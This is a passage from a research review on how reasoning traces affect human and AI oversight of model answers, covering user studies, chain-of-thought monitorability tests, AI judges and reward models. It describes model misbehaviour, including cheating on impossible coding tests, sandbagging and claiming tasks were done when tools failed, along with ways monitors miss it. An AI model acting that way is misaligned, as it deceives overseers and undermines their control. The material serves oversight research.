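Before seeing R1's answer, people said whether they knew the solution, might find it with more time, or could not solve the problem. The published percentages imply that people who did not claim to know the solution made correct judgements 60 per cent of the time with traces, compared with 47 per cent with answers alone. People who claimed to know the solution did best with the answer alone, at 80 per cent, compared with 64 per cent with traces, but the 64 per cent figure seems to be based on only 11 judgements.

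This suggests that people can learn something from a trace even if they could not have solved the problem themselves. For example, they might notice a contradiction or an abrupt guess. After each judgement, participants said whether the explanation had helped them understand how the model reached its answer. The counts in the next table are calculated from the percentages Palod and colleagues report for traces.

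| Reader's view of the trace | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted |
|---|---|---|
| Helpful | 55 of 62 (89%) | 43 of 51 (84%) |
| Not helpful | 20 of 38 (53%) | 11 of 49 (22%) |

When people found a trace helpful, they accepted nearly every answer, right or wrong. They were much better at telling right answers from wrong ones when they found the trace unhelpful. But people rated the trace after judging the answer, so some may have called it unhelpful because they had already rejected the answer.

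People rated the one-sided explanations helpful most often, in 83 per cent of cases, compared with 56.5 per cent for the traces. The model that wrote those explanations had only the problem and R1's answer, so it had no information about how R1 had reached that answer.

### Arguments for and against

The percentages imply that people accepted 110 of 192 answers both with two-sided explanations and with answers alone, so the explanations did not make them more sceptical overall. But 65 of the accepted answers were right with two-sided explanations, compared with 58 with answers alone. If the effect is real, the explanations helped people choose which answers to accept, but the evidence is a difference of seven answers.

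For the wrong answer to the baker's problem, 5 bags, a two-sided explanation might include an argument in favour, that 30 ÷ 6 = 5, and an argument against, that the baker sold those 30 rolls and packed the remaining 18. A reader who had missed the second point could check it against the question in seconds.

A right answer has fewer real errors to criticize. In one example from the paper, R1 evaluated an integral correctly, and the argument against its answer was mostly a list of mistakes that someone could have made, such as forgetting a factor of ½, with no claim that R1 had made them. Readers may have noticed that the objections were hypothetical when the answer was right and concrete when it was wrong, but the experiment did not test this.

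A two-sided explanation can help a reader without being faithful, but the model writing it has to find the real error in a wrong answer. Otherwise, its case against that answer would be weak.

### Solving problems with a model's help

In other experiments, people solved problems with a model's help. In *Explaining Too Much?*, Fernandes, Buschek and colleagues (2026) gave 559 people ten logical reasoning problems in the style of the LSAT, the American law school admission test. People could ask the model anything, but had to choose one of several options themselves. One group saw only the model's answers, another saw the full reasoning traces before the answers, and a third saw summaries of the reasoning along with the answers. The models answered five of the ten problems correctly, so anyone who always copied them would have scored 5.

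| | Answer alone | Full trace | Summary |
|---|---|---|---|
| Problems solved, out of 10 | 6.18 | 5.46 | 6.11 |
| People's estimate of their own score | 7.92 | 7.91 | 8.07 |
| Trust in the AI, from 1 to 5 | 3.61 | 3.80 | 3.83 |

The cleanest comparison is between summaries and answers alone, because GPT-5 produced both. Summaries raised trust by 0.22 points, about a third of a standard deviation, but did not help people solve more problems.

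People with full traces solved fewer problems than either other group, but estimated their scores at about the same level. However, a different model, gpt-oss-20b, wrote the full traces, and people had to press a button to see its final answer. Fernandes and colleagues chose only problems on which the two models performed equally well, but the traces may still have differed in style or kinds of mistakes. The lower scores are therefore weak evidence that reading a full trace is worse than reading a summary of the same trace.

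People's accounts of how they used the model suggest why more reasoning did not help. In the full-trace group, 35 per cent relied mainly on the model for answers, while 21 per cent worked out their own answer and then compared it with the model's. Among people shown summaries, 28 per cent relied mainly on the model and 29 per cent compared its answer with their own. About a tenth of the full-trace group found the traces a burden, and one person asked the model to "dumb it down".

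Both kinds of reasoning made using the system more enjoyable. Fernandes and colleagues found that enjoyment predicted how much people overestimated their scores, even after accounting for trust. They suggest that people mistook a smooth interaction for a sign that they were doing well. This is a correlation, so believing they were doing well may also have made people enjoy the task more.

### Finding a planted error

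Lim and colleagues tested whether the format of the reasoning affects how easily people find errors in it. They had GPT-5 write solutions in six formats and kept the 27 problems it solved correctly in every format. They planted one error in each of 42 solutions. Fifty people, recruited through announcements in university classes, looked for errors in altered and unaltered solutions and later said which format they preferred.

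| Format | Preferred overall | False alarms on unaltered traces | Planted errors located |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain steps | 22% | 7.7% | 95.5% |
| Plan, then solution | 26% | 19.2% | 57.1% |
| Series of subproblems | 22% | 20.8% | 90.5% |
| General template, then solution | 14% | 17.4% | 52.2% |
| Trace backed by a majority of samples | 0% | 12.5% | 73.2% |
| Direct answer | 6% | 12.5% | 60.0% |

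More people preferred the format with a plan than any other, but with it they located only 57 per cent of the errors and raised false alarms on nearly a fifth of the unaltered traces. They located the most errors and raised the fewest false alarms with plain steps. People most often chose subproblems as the format that best supported critical evaluation. They located 90.5 per cent of the errors in that format but also raised the most false alarms.

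These percentages come from small samples. Each person looked for errors in one problem, shown in all six formats, so each format received at most 50 judgements, divided between altered and unaltered traces. The gap between 7.7 and 20.8 per cent amounts to a few false alarms. The tests also differed somewhat between formats, because Lim and colleagues planted errors in factual questions only for subproblems and templates.

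People who can find a planted error when asked may not look for errors in ordinary use. The experiment therefore measured how well people could check the traces, but not how often they would. It still gives a reason not to choose a format by asking people which one they like.

### Flawed reasoning and confident wording

In *Seeing the Reasoning*, Sun, Wei and colleagues (2026) varied the reasoning shown with an answer while keeping the answer the same. They asked 68 people to decide whether to accept a model's answers to factual questions. Half of the rationales were correct, and half contained a factual or logical flaw. Some ended with a statement that the model was certain or uncertain of its reasoning.

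People accepted 94 per cent of the answers with correct rationales and 86 per cent of those with flawed ones. They accepted 96 per cent when the rationale included a sentence expressing certainty, 84 per cent when it included one expressing uncertainty, and 91 per cent when it included neither. The 12-point gap between certainty and uncertainty was larger than the 8-point gap between correct and flawed reasoning, although the added sentence contained no evidence about the question.

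People should not necessarily have rejected more answers with flawed rationales, because an answer can be correct even when its rationale is flawed. In the paper's example, the model correctly answers that Miami is not on the American West Coast. The flawed rationale first places Miami in California, then says it is on the Atlantic and reaches the same answer. Rejecting that answer would have been a mistake, and many readers would already have known where Miami is. The acceptance rates show that people noticed flaws in the reasoning, but not that noticing them led to better decisions.

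Sun and colleagues had no condition without a rationale, so their experiment cannot show whether seeing any reasoning was better than seeing none. Some participants said that a mismatch between the reasoning and the answer made them wary even when the answer seemed right. Such wariness is sensible if they want to know whether the system is reliable in general, although it can lead them to reject a right answer.

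### Knowledge that the model lacks

An overseer often knows something that the model does not. *Revealing AI Reasoning Increases Trust but Crowds Out Unique Human Knowledge* (Chen, Gao and Liang, 2025) tested whether seeing the model's reasoning interferes with people's use of such knowledge. In the study, 752 people acted as hiring managers and predicted which candidates a company would hire. A formula determined the correct decisions from ratings of education, experience and personality fit, and it gave personality fit the most weight.

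The researchers never gave the model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, the rating for personality fit. People didn't see it in the first 20 rounds either. In the next 20 they did, and the researchers told them that the model lacked it. In every round, people made an initial decision, saw the model's recommendation and then made a final decision, earning money for each correct one. Depending on their group, they saw no reasoning, brief reasoning with one line of argument, or extensive reasoning with three lines of argument leading to the same recommendation.

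| | No reasoning | Brief reasoning | Extensive reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agreement with the model, same information | 88.7% | 90.0% | 90.7% |
| Agreement with the model, extra information | 77.3% | 81.3% | 81.7% |
| Gain in accuracy from the extra information | 18.2% | 16.2% | 15.0% |

Once people had the extra rating, those who saw reasoning agreed with the model about 4 percentage points more often than those who did not. They also gained less accuracy from the extra rating, and the differences were statistically significant for both lengths of reasoning. Chen and colleagues conclude that seeing the reasoning made people trust the model too much and neglect what they knew. People made an initial decision before they saw the model's recommendation, so it could not have shaped their first impression of the candidate.

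However, the gain in accuracy is measured from the first half of the experiment to the second, and the paper notes that reasoning modestly improved accuracy in the first half. A higher starting point would reduce the gain even if people did equally well in the second half with or without the reasoning. The higher agreement is more direct evidence of deference, since people knew that the model lacked the most important rating. But agreement alone does not show how often the recommendations people deferred to were wrong.

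The researchers had also edited the model's reasoning into a set number of arguments for its recommendation before showing it to people. A raw trace that went back and forth between hiring and rejecting a candidate might have conveyed more doubt.

### Why the results differ

The studies disagree partly because they measured different things. Fernandes and colleagues found higher trust ratings with no improvement in scores, while Chen and colleagues found more agreement with the model. Neither trust ratings nor overall agreement rates separate right answers from wrong ones. Palod and colleagues did separate them, and their figures are more favourable to traces than their conclusion is.

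It also matters whether readers can check an answer in other ways. An LSAT problem contains everything needed to solve it, so people who saw only the model's answer could still reason about the problem themselves. High-school graduates who saw only an answer to a difficult physics problem had little basis for judging it, and their judgements were barely better than guesses. A trace could add more for the physics problems, even if it was far from a complete guide to correctness.

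The effort required to use the trace may also have mattered, but researchers draw different predictions from earlier work by Vasconcelos and colleagues. Fernandes and colleagues take it to predict that explanations that demand effort will reduce overreliance, and they present their full-trace result as evidence against this. Lim and colleagues take it to mean that people verify only when it is easy, so long traces should discourage checking. The full-trace result fits that second reading, though the different models and the answer button complicate the comparison.

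The best presentation depends on how often the model is wrong. The table shows the percentage of judgements that would be correct at different levels of model accuracy if people accepted right and wrong answers at the same rates as in Palod and colleagues' experiment.

| Model's answers that are right | Answer alone | Trace | Two-sided explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 49% | 52% | 56% |
| 50% | 53% | 60–61% | 60% |
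| 90% | 59% | 72% | 66% |

Reasoning traces do better when the model is mostly accurate, because they raise acceptance of right answers, while two-sided explanations do better when it is mostly inaccurate, because they lower acceptance of wrong ones. Experiments in which half the answers are wrong therefore can't show which presentation works best for a model that is right 90 per cent of the time. A person who accepted every answer from such a model would judge 90 per cent of them correctly, which is more than people achieve with any of these presentations. Accepting everything would still be a poor policy if the few wrong answers had serious consequences.

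In practice, acceptance rates would probably change as people learned how reliable the model was. People might also check less carefully when errors are rare. None of these experiments followed people long enough to observe these changes under realistic conditions.

The errors also differed in origin, since R1 made its own mistakes on the exam problems, while researchers planted the errors in the traces that Lim and colleagues tested. A planted error is usually confined to one step, but a model's own error may begin with a misunderstanding that makes all the later steps look consistent, as when the baker's model divides the sold rolls into bags.

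### From lay readers to professional overseers

Most participants in these experiments were online workers or students. A doctor reviewing a diagnosis can often order a test, and an engineer reviewing code can often run it, so neither has to rely on the model's explanation. Participants in the exam and hiring tasks had no similar way to check answers. Professionals may also know which kinds of mistakes to expect.

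It isn't clear that expertise makes people harder to persuade. Chen and colleagues suggest that experts might rely less on the model because they trust their own knowledge more, or rely on it more because its reasoning uses the technical language of their field. In Fernandes and colleagues' experiment, the 39 people who had taken the LSAT before scored slightly lower than the others (5.56 compared with 5.95), but taking a test once doesn't make someone an expert, so this is weak evidence about professional judgement.

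Lay readers are a better stand-in for professionals who oversee a model that can solve problems they cannot. These overseers may understand every term in the trace and still be unable to solve the problem themselves. The high-school graduates were in a similar position with the exam problems, so their difficulty in rejecting wrong answers is relevant to expert oversight. The exact rates would not carry over to people with more knowledge, time and tools.

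A more direct test would give professionals model answers containing real errors at a realistic frequency, with and without the reasoning, and record how often they accepted right and wrong answers. It could also compare problems where the true answer is one click away with problems where it is not, as Fernandes and colleagues propose. If the reasoning improved decisions only when the answer was easy to look up, its main value would be in showing people what to check with other tools.

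## Do AI overseers judge better when reasoning is written out?

Models write far more reasoning than people could read, so developers have other models read it. Written reasoning helps these AI overseers more when they look for misconduct than when they judge whether an answer is right. Developers also train some overseers to write their own reasoning before giving a verdict.

### Testing a monitor

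In December 2025, Guan, Wang and colleagues, in *Monitoring Monitorability*, tested how well one model, the monitor, could predict a stated property of another model's behaviour. OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* (2025), a summary of the same work, counts 13 evaluations with 24 environments. There are three kinds of test:

- **Intervention tests** change the prompt and ask whether the change affected the model's behaviour. For example, the prompt for a medical diagnosis might include the patient's own guess. The researchers tell the monitor that the guess was there even when it wasn't, so the two versions differ only in what the model wrote.
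- **Process tests** use problems with only a few known solutions. One asks for the speed of a muon, a short-lived particle, that travels 1,000 metres before it decays. Experts listed three routes to the answer, and the monitor has to find one of them in the trace.
- **Outcome-property tests** use behaviour that the output itself reveals. If a coding task is impossible and the model's code still passes the tests, the model must have cheated, and the monitor has to notice.

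The score, g-mean², is the product of two rates:

$$g\text{-mean}^2=\text{true positive rate}\times\text{true negative rate}$$

The true positive rate is how often the monitor flags cases that have the property, and the true negative rate is how often it leaves other cases alone. A monitor with rates of 0.8 and 0.9 scores 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.72. A monitor that flags everything has rates of 1 and 0, so it scores 0. It would still have 90 per cent accuracy if 90 of 100 outputs involved cheating, which is why Guan and colleagues did not use accuracy.

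Intervention tests use the adjusted formula given earlier, which accounts for answers that would have matched the hint anyway. Process tests use only the true positive rate, because a model that gets the answer wrong may still have used a valid method and made an arithmetic error.

The score does not depend on how common the property is, so researchers can use it to compare models that misbehave at different rates. For the same reason, it does not show how many alarms would be false in practice. If the property is rare, most alarms could be false, as with METR's clue detector.

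### What monitors gain from traces

The usual monitor was GPT-5 Thinking, set to reason at length. It read the model's reasoning trace alone, its actions and final answers alone, or all of these. Monitors that read only the trace did significantly better than those that read only actions and answers, at every level of reasoning effort that Guan and colleagues tested. Monitors that read everything generally did best.

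The gain varied. Monitors did poorly on a test in which the model judges who is in the wrong in a personal anecdote and may lean towards the user's opinion. They also missed some cases in which a model claimed to have done a task even though its tools had failed. Guan and colleagues point out that a model can tell this kind of lie without reasoning about it first. Of the tested models, Claude 3.7 Sonnet was the hardest to monitor from its reasoning traces, but it was relatively easy to monitor from its actions. However, all the monitors were OpenAI models and may have been better at interpreting the habits of other OpenAI models.

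Longer traces were generally easier to monitor. Guan and colleagues found that a developer could often replace a large model that reasons briefly with a smaller one that reasons for longer, and get much better monitorability with a small loss of capability. The smaller model needs more computation in total, and they call this extra computation the "monitorability tax". The finding rests on a series of models that OpenAI trained once each, and one of them was far from the trend.

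A developer can also get more text to monitor by asking a model follow-up questions afterward. When OpenAI did this, asking for example whether the model had used a hint in a meaningful way, monitors improved, especially where the original reasoning was short. Most of the benefit came from the new reasoning the models produced, and monitors that saw only the replies improved less.

The length of a reasoning trace may matter less than its content. The smaller model that Xiong and colleagues trained became less monitorable on average when they allowed it longer traces. Guan and colleagues mostly varied how long an already trained model reasoned, which is different from training a model under a larger limit.

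Guan and colleagues followed two of OpenAI's large training runs, for early versions of o3 and GPT-5.1 Codex Max, to see how further reinforcement learning affects monitorability. Average monitorability rose considerably at the start and then largely held steady, with a notable dip in the middle of the GPT-5.1 Codex Max run. It mostly rose and fell with the length of the traces. The early rise matches what Xiong and colleagues saw in much smaller models. OpenAI concludes that reinforcement learning at this scale does not materially reduce monitorability, but acknowledges that it studied only two runs and that much longer training could still reduce it.

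### Correcting for noise

Late in the o3 training run, the score appeared to collapse on one test, which gives the model a reason to sandbag, or answer badly on purpose. Guan, Wang and colleagues traced this drop to noise in their method (*Open Sourcing Monitorability Evaluations*, April 2026).

Suppose a model gets a question wrong 30 per cent of the time, whether or not it has a reason to fail. If it is sampled 30 times under each condition, it might by chance give 11 wrong answers with the reason and 8 without it. The original method would treat at least 3 of the 11 as deliberate. A monitor that correctly flagged none of them would score zero on that question.

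The new method includes a question only if the shares of wrong answers in 18 samples of each kind differ by more than 1.96 standard errors. If 7 samples of one kind and 5 of the other were wrong, the difference would be 0.11 and the threshold about 0.31, so the method would exclude the question. For included questions, it calculates the score from the other 12 samples of each kind, because using the same samples for both steps would favour questions where chance had exaggerated the effect.

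After the correction, fewer than a tenth of the sandbagging questions qualified from about step 600, too few to report a score. The model had mostly stopped sandbagging, so there was little for the monitor to detect. OpenAI released the corrected code with most of its test data so that other developers could report the same measure.

### Model judges and wrong answers

An AI judge may be worse at deciding whether an answer is right when it sees the reasoning behind it. In *How Long Reasoning Chains Influence LLMs' Judgment of Answer Factuality*, Tu, Ni and Bi (2026) had ten models judge answers with and without the reasoning that led to them. They drew 500 questions from each of four collections, two of factual questions and two of mathematics problems.

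The paper reports accepted wrong answers as a share of all answers. The table converts the paper's figures for Natural Questions, a set of short factual questions, into the share of wrong answers and the share of right answers that each judge accepted. The last column multiplies the share of wrong answers rejected by the share of right answers accepted, which is g-mean² with "the answer is wrong" as the property. Each cell gives the figure without the trace, then with it.

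| Who wrote the answers | Judge | Wrong answers accepted | Right answers accepted | g-mean² |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | Qwen3-8B | 50% → 86% | 84% → 96% | 0.42 → 0.14 |
| Qwen3-8B | GPT-4o | 30% → 29% | 89% → 83% | 0.62 → 0.59 |
| Qwen3-8B | DeepSeek-V3.1 | 45% → 23% | 91% → 75% | 0.50 → 0.57 |
| Qwen3-8B | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 29% → 8% | 91% → 56% | 0.65 → 0.52 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | Qwen3-8B | 23% → 91% | 74% → 98% | 0.57 → 0.09 |
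| DeepSeek-V3.1 | GPT-4o | 17% → 87% | 94% → 97% | 0.78 → 0.12 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | DeepSeek-V3.1 | 18% → 94% | 78% → 98% | 0.64 → 0.06 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 12% → 63% | 92% → 78% | 0.81 → 0.29 |

When Qwen3-8B wrote the answers, all seven judges that Tu and colleagues class as weak accepted more wrong answers after seeing its reasoning traces. One trace put the Green Day song "21 Guns" on the wrong album, then named the wrong woman as the girl in the song's video. Everything after the first mistake was consistent with it, and weak judges accepted the answer.

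Tu and colleagues conclude that strong judges use traces more selectively. With traces, DeepSeek-V3.1 did get better at telling Qwen3-8B's right answers from its wrong ones, but Claude Sonnet 4.5 mainly became stricter, rejecting more wrong answers and also nearly half of the right ones. Claude's accuracy rose from 75.8 to 84.0 per cent, but 77 per cent of the answers were wrong, so a judge could score 77 per cent by rejecting everything.

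The strong judges lost their advantage when DeepSeek-V3.1 wrote the answers. GPT-4o went from accepting about one in six wrong answers to nearly nine in ten. Claude accepted more wrong answers and rejected more correct ones. Tu and colleagues suspect that DeepSeek-V3.1's traces look unusually plausible and well organized, but they did not test this. The traces misled DeepSeek-V3.1 itself more than any other judge, but GPT-4o did little better, so familiarity cannot fully explain the result.

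On easy mathematics problems, the same tendency can look like an improvement. GPT-4o's verdicts on DeepSeek-V3.1's answers to GSM8K problems were correct 66.4 per cent of the time without traces and 95.0 per cent with them. But 95.6 per cent of the answers were right, so accepting every answer would have been slightly more accurate. Of the 22 wrong answers, GPT-4o accepted 5 without traces and 16 with them.

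This illusion disappears on a balanced set of harder problems, with 70 right and 70 wrong answers from Qwen3-8B. Qwen3-8B accepted 37 of its own 70 wrong answers when judging without the reasoning traces and 59 when judging with them. GPT-4o accepted 1 without the traces and 6 with them. The smaller Llama model, however, judged slightly better with the traces.

### Irrelevant facts in a trace

To find out what the judges were responding to, Tu and colleagues added true but irrelevant facts to the traces, such as how long the Earth takes to orbit the Sun, and left the answers unchanged. The table shows the share of answers the judges accepted on a sample of factual questions, where 44.8 per cent of all the answers were right.

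| Judge | Original trace | Facts added at the start | Facts added at the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 91.0% | 61.0% | 86.0% |
| Llama3-8B | 97.2% | 92.8% | 95.4% |
| GPT-4o | 48.6% | 18.4% | 39.2% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 24.4% | 1.0% | 1.8% |

When the unrelated facts came at the start, GPT-4o must have rejected more than half of the right answers, and DeepSeek-V3.1 rejected nearly all of them. These facts had no bearing on whether the answer was right, though a judge might reasonably distrust a model that starts discussing the Earth's orbit in the middle of a question about music. Strong judges reacted to the interruption at least as much as weak ones.

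Making the added facts false usually lowered acceptance further, though not consistently. GPT-4o accepted 13.4 per cent of answers when one of the facts at the start was false and 23.4 per cent when most were false.

Two features of the study may have made the judges look worse than they could be. Tu and colleagues told them to say "certain" if they were sure the answer was right and "uncertain" otherwise, so a judge could reject an answer it only mildly doubted. The judges also had to answer without reasoning first, and might have caught more errors if they had worked through the question.

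### Why misconduct is easier to spot than error

To detect cheating, a monitor needs evidence of what the model did and why, which may appear only in the reasoning trace. If a model writes, "The tests only use these three inputs, so I'll return the expected outputs," a monitor can identify this as cheating even if it could not write the correct program itself.

When a model's answer is simply mistaken, its reasoning contains nothing of this kind. The trace that divides the baker's 30 sold rolls into bags of 6 accurately records a misreading of the question. To catch the mistake, a judge has to reread the question and work out which rolls go into bags. A factual question may involve no steps to check, in which case the judge has to know the answer already. Tu and colleagues doubt that a judge can reliably assess the reasoning behind an answer if it can't tell whether the answer is right.

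A model's reasoning trace is not independent evidence for its answer, because the same mistaken belief can produce both. A longer trace may only make that belief more persuasive. Traces that reflected the model's actual reasoning more faithfully would help a monitor detect cheating, but they would not make a mistaken belief easier to recognize as false.

Traces can still help a judge when they record doubt. In one of Tu and colleagues' examples, a model answered that Toyota came to the United States in 1958, but the answer key had 1957. Its trace included a note that some sources might give 1957. A judge that reads the trace has a reason for caution that it would not get from the answer alone.

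The two studies are hard to compare directly because OpenAI's monitor could reason at length, while Tu and colleagues' judges could not reason. OpenAI's process tests also leave out every problem the model got wrong. A fairer comparison would have the same judge read the same traces and say both whether the model cheated and whether its answer was right.

Reasoning traces also don't reliably reveal what influenced a model. *Chain of Thought Monitoring Can Fail Even When CoT Is Necessary* (2026) reports monitoring failures even when the model needed its trace to reach the answer.

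### Turning a preference into a verifiable reward

The obvious remedy for a judge that answers too quickly is to train it to reason first. But RLVR needs an answer key, which a request for advice or an essay does not have. Whitehouse, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *J1*, therefore constructed pairs of responses in which they already knew which was better.

For 5,000 mathematics questions, the worse response was one that missed the known answer. For 17,000 ordinary requests, a model produced the worse response by altering the request and answering the altered version. For example, if the request was for a polite reply to a customer whose bread was stale, the model might write a good reply about bread that arrived late, which would be a poor response to the original request.

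The judge reads the request and both responses, writes out its reasoning and names the better response. It receives a reward of 1 if its verdict matches the label and 0 otherwise, and GRPO reinforces the reasoning along with the verdict. The label comes from how the researchers made the pair, so no person has to compare the responses.

AI judges often favour a response because of its position in the pair. Whitehouse and colleagues therefore showed each pair in both orders, and in one version they gave the reward only if the judge was right both times. If each judgement is rewarded separately, a judge that always picks the first response gets half the maximum reward, and so, on average, does one that guesses at random. Requiring both judgements to be right reduces this to nothing for the judge that always picks the first response and to a quarter for the one that guesses.

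Chen, Li and colleagues (2025), in *RM-R1*, used existing collections of labelled pairs and gave the judge a reward of +1 when its verdict matched the label and −1 when it didn't. Their prompt tells the judge to solve a mathematics or coding problem itself before comparing the responses. For other requests, the judge first lists criteria and gives each a weight. Before RLVR, they fine-tuned the judge on about 9,000 examples of reasoning from stronger models.

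### Gains in accuracy

The table compares J1's 70-billion-parameter judge with the Llama model it started from and with EvalPlanner, an earlier judge. EvalPlanner learned from the same pairs, but it was trained on preferences between stored examples of reasoning. Figures are percentages of correct verdicts.

| Benchmark | Llama before training | J1 | EvalPlanner | DeepSeek-R1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
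| Pairs with one verifiably right response | 65.7 | 72.9 | 70.2 | 76.5 |
| RewardBench (chat, safety, reasoning) | 85.4 | 93.3 | 93.8 | 90.6 |
| JudgeBench (hard pairs, right in both orders) | 48.6 | 60.0 | 56.6 | 68.9 |
| Pairs that people had voted on | 65.9 | 66.3 | 65.6 | 68.0 |

J1's judge became clearly better at recognizing right answers but hardly improved at predicting which response people had preferred. This may be because its training pairs contain no human votes and the worse response in each pair has a definite fault, whereas in everyday comparisons both responses may be acceptable. The 8-billion-parameter version did improve at predicting human votes, from 56.4 to 60.3 per cent, though it started lower.

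Chen and colleagues reported that RLVR alone raised a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model's RewardBench score from 85.8 to 89.5 per cent. Adding instructions about criteria and question types raised it to 90.8, and adding the starter examples raised it to 91.4. RLVR alone accounts for about two-thirds of the total gain on this benchmark, though they describe it as insufficient.

*JudgeLRM* (2025) applied reinforcement learning without starter examples to Qwen models with 3 and 7 billion parameters. The larger model's gains over ordinary fine-tuning were greatest in subjects where more of the judgements required reasoning. In Chen and colleagues' comparison across three benchmarks, JudgeLRM averaged 64.3 per cent and their own 7-billion-parameter judge averaged 73.9 per cent.

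### Do the written reasons carry the verdict?

Like any outcome reward, these rewards don't measure the quality of the reasoning. A guess is also more likely to be rewarded than in most mathematics, because there are only two options.

Suppose half of a judge's arguments are sound, and that sound arguments lead to the right verdict 90 per cent of the time and flawed ones 55 per cent. By the theorem from Wen and colleagues, the average advantage of a sound argument is then about 0.39. On an open question where flawed arguments succeeded only 5 per cent of the time, it would be about 0.85. GRPO therefore favours sound arguments less strongly in a judge than in a model that solves open problems. Rewarding only verdicts that are right in both orders should help, because a lucky guess would have to succeed twice.

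Chen and colleagues provide some evidence that writing out reasons improves a judge's verdicts. They fine-tuned one judge on about 9,000 verdicts alone and another on the same verdicts with reasoning. Across three benchmarks, the judge trained on verdicts alone averaged 76.6 per cent and the one trained with reasoning averaged 79.2. Most of the difference came from one benchmark, RMB, and on RewardBench it was only 0.2 points. The reasoning came from stronger models, so the second judge may also have learned something from them about what makes a good response.

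A benefit of this kind does not show that the judge reached a particular verdict for the reasons it gave. Chen and colleagues conclude from a case study that their judge faithfully follows its own criteria. Asked to compare two lists of symptoms of sickle-cell disease, it gave accuracy a weight of 40 per cent, criticized one list for including atypical symptoms and chose the other. This explanation seems sensible, but a judge that had made its choice before writing out any reasoning could have given the same one.

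The starter examples are a further reason for doubt, because Chen and colleagues told the stronger models which response was better and asked them to justify it. The judge therefore learned from arguments that started with the conclusion. *JPO* (2026), which trains a model to predict the outcomes of criminal cases, describes this risk. In early experiments, its teacher model knew the court's decision and reasoned backwards from it. Instructing the teacher to reason forwards from the facts improved sentencing predictions.

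*JPO* also tested its model by altering facts that should change the legal outcome. The prediction changed in the expected direction 83 per cent of the time, compared with 61 per cent after ordinary fine-tuning and 43 per cent before any fine-tuning. This is good evidence that the predictions respond to relevant facts, but weaker evidence that they depend on the written reasoning, because a model could take account of the facts without using what it wrote.

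The order of the responses, which should be irrelevant, also influenced the judges in J1. When Whitehouse and colleagues swapped two responses, the 70-billion-parameter judge reversed its verdict on 21.9 per cent of the pairs with one verifiably right response. The 8-billion-parameter judge did so on 36.8 per cent, or 28.7 per cent with the stricter reward. In each of these pairs, the judge wrote reasons for one response and then reasons for the other, though only their positions had changed. Nisbett and Wilson's shoppers similarly gave reasons for choosing stockings when position had influenced their choice. The judge's reasons may still have led to its verdict, if the order affected the reasons first.

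Whitehouse and colleagues also trained a judge that scores one response at a time, so the order of the responses cannot affect its scores. At 8 billion parameters, this judge was right on 53.8 per cent of the same pairs and gave both responses equal scores in 9.4 per cent of cases. The judge that compares responses was right in both orders on 39.1 per cent. Scoring responses separately removes one irrelevant influence but does not show what the scores do depend on.

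Researchers have hardly tested whether AI judges' verdicts depend on the reasons they write out, although methods for doing so exist. One is to cut the reasoning short and see how early the verdict is settled. Another is to reverse the judge's assessment of the most heavily weighted criterion and see whether its choice changes. *Faithful or Fabricated?* (2026) proposes a causal framework for this question, using judges that compare document summaries.

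*Judging the Justification* (2026) tries to improve the reasons themselves by training a judge on preferences between its arguments as well as on its verdicts. An argument counts as good if its reasons are valid and well supported. The resulting judge was more accurate than strong existing judges. But a judge can give valid reasons that did not produce its verdict, and a reward based only on the text cannot detect this, as *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026) points out.

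The quality of a judge's reasons matters more when the judge helps to train other models. In *Reasoning over mathematical objects* (2026), a 32-billion-parameter judge trained by J1's method supplied the reward for smaller models. These models did better at mathematics and at following open-ended instructions than models trained with a rule-based mathematics checker or a conventional reward model. But *Judging the Justification* cites a study, *RationaleRM*, in which some reward models with high benchmark accuracy gave flawed reasons and performed poorly as a source of reward. A developer who picks a judge by accuracy alone could therefore train other models on the judge's mistakes.

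## Will more capable models keep writing their reasoning out?

People can oversee a model through its reasoning trace only if the model writes one. Current models do so partly because they have to. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni and colleagues, 2025) explains why they have to and why this may not last. Its roughly 40 authors come from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and other organizations.

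### The argument from necessity

A transformer passes each token through a stack of layers, and each layer builds on the results of the layers below it. Layer 41 can also use what layer 40 computed for earlier tokens. But nothing layer 40 computes can reach layer 10, for this token or any later one, unless the model writes a token, which then enters at the bottom of the stack. A chain of reasoning with more steps than the stack has layers therefore has to pass through the trace.

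Suppose a problem takes *S* steps that have to happen one after another, and the network can do *D* of them per token. Before it can answer, the model must write at least this many tokens:

$$\left\lceil \frac{S}{D}\right\rceil-1$$

The brackets mean rounding up. If each of 100 layers does one step, a computation of 1,000 steps needs ten passes through the network, and so at least nine written tokens.

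Korbak and colleagues conclude that a transformer must use its reasoning trace as working memory on sufficiently difficult tasks, and that people can understand the trace by default because models learn from human text. The architecture makes writing necessary on these tasks, but the readable English is learned, and further training can change it.

The bound is also very low. A nine-token trace would give a monitor almost nothing to read, and real traces run to thousands of tokens. One likely reason real traces are so much longer is that a token carries little information, at most about 17 bits if the model chooses from 100,000 possible tokens, while each layer passes the next a vector of thousands of numbers. Another is that models learned to reason from people's worked solutions, which proceed in small steps. Neither reason guarantees that traces will stay this long.

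Korbak and colleagues distinguish this necessity from a propensity to think out loud. A model that could solve the baker's problem in a single pass but writes out the steps anyway is showing propensity. Evidence for necessity comes from harder cases, such as the METR clues that models could not use without writing out the work. In a replication for a research fellowship, Dhoot found the same pattern in eleven models. They followed simple hints readily but wrote out their reasoning when a hint required real computation.

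Korbak and colleagues do not claim that written reasoning guarantees good oversight, even where a model has to write its reasoning out. The trace may contain harmless steps while the steps that matter happen inside the network. Some dangerous actions may also need little reasoning, especially once people routinely trust AI systems with important tasks. For example, an agent that already has access to a company's database can delete it without a long plan.

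### Stronger base models

A model needs to write less if *S* falls or *D* rises. Better pretraining probably lowers *S*. Someone who knows that 4 × 12 is 48 needs one step instead of adding 12 four times. Similarly, a network that has learned more facts and patterns can reach an answer in fewer steps with the same number of layers.

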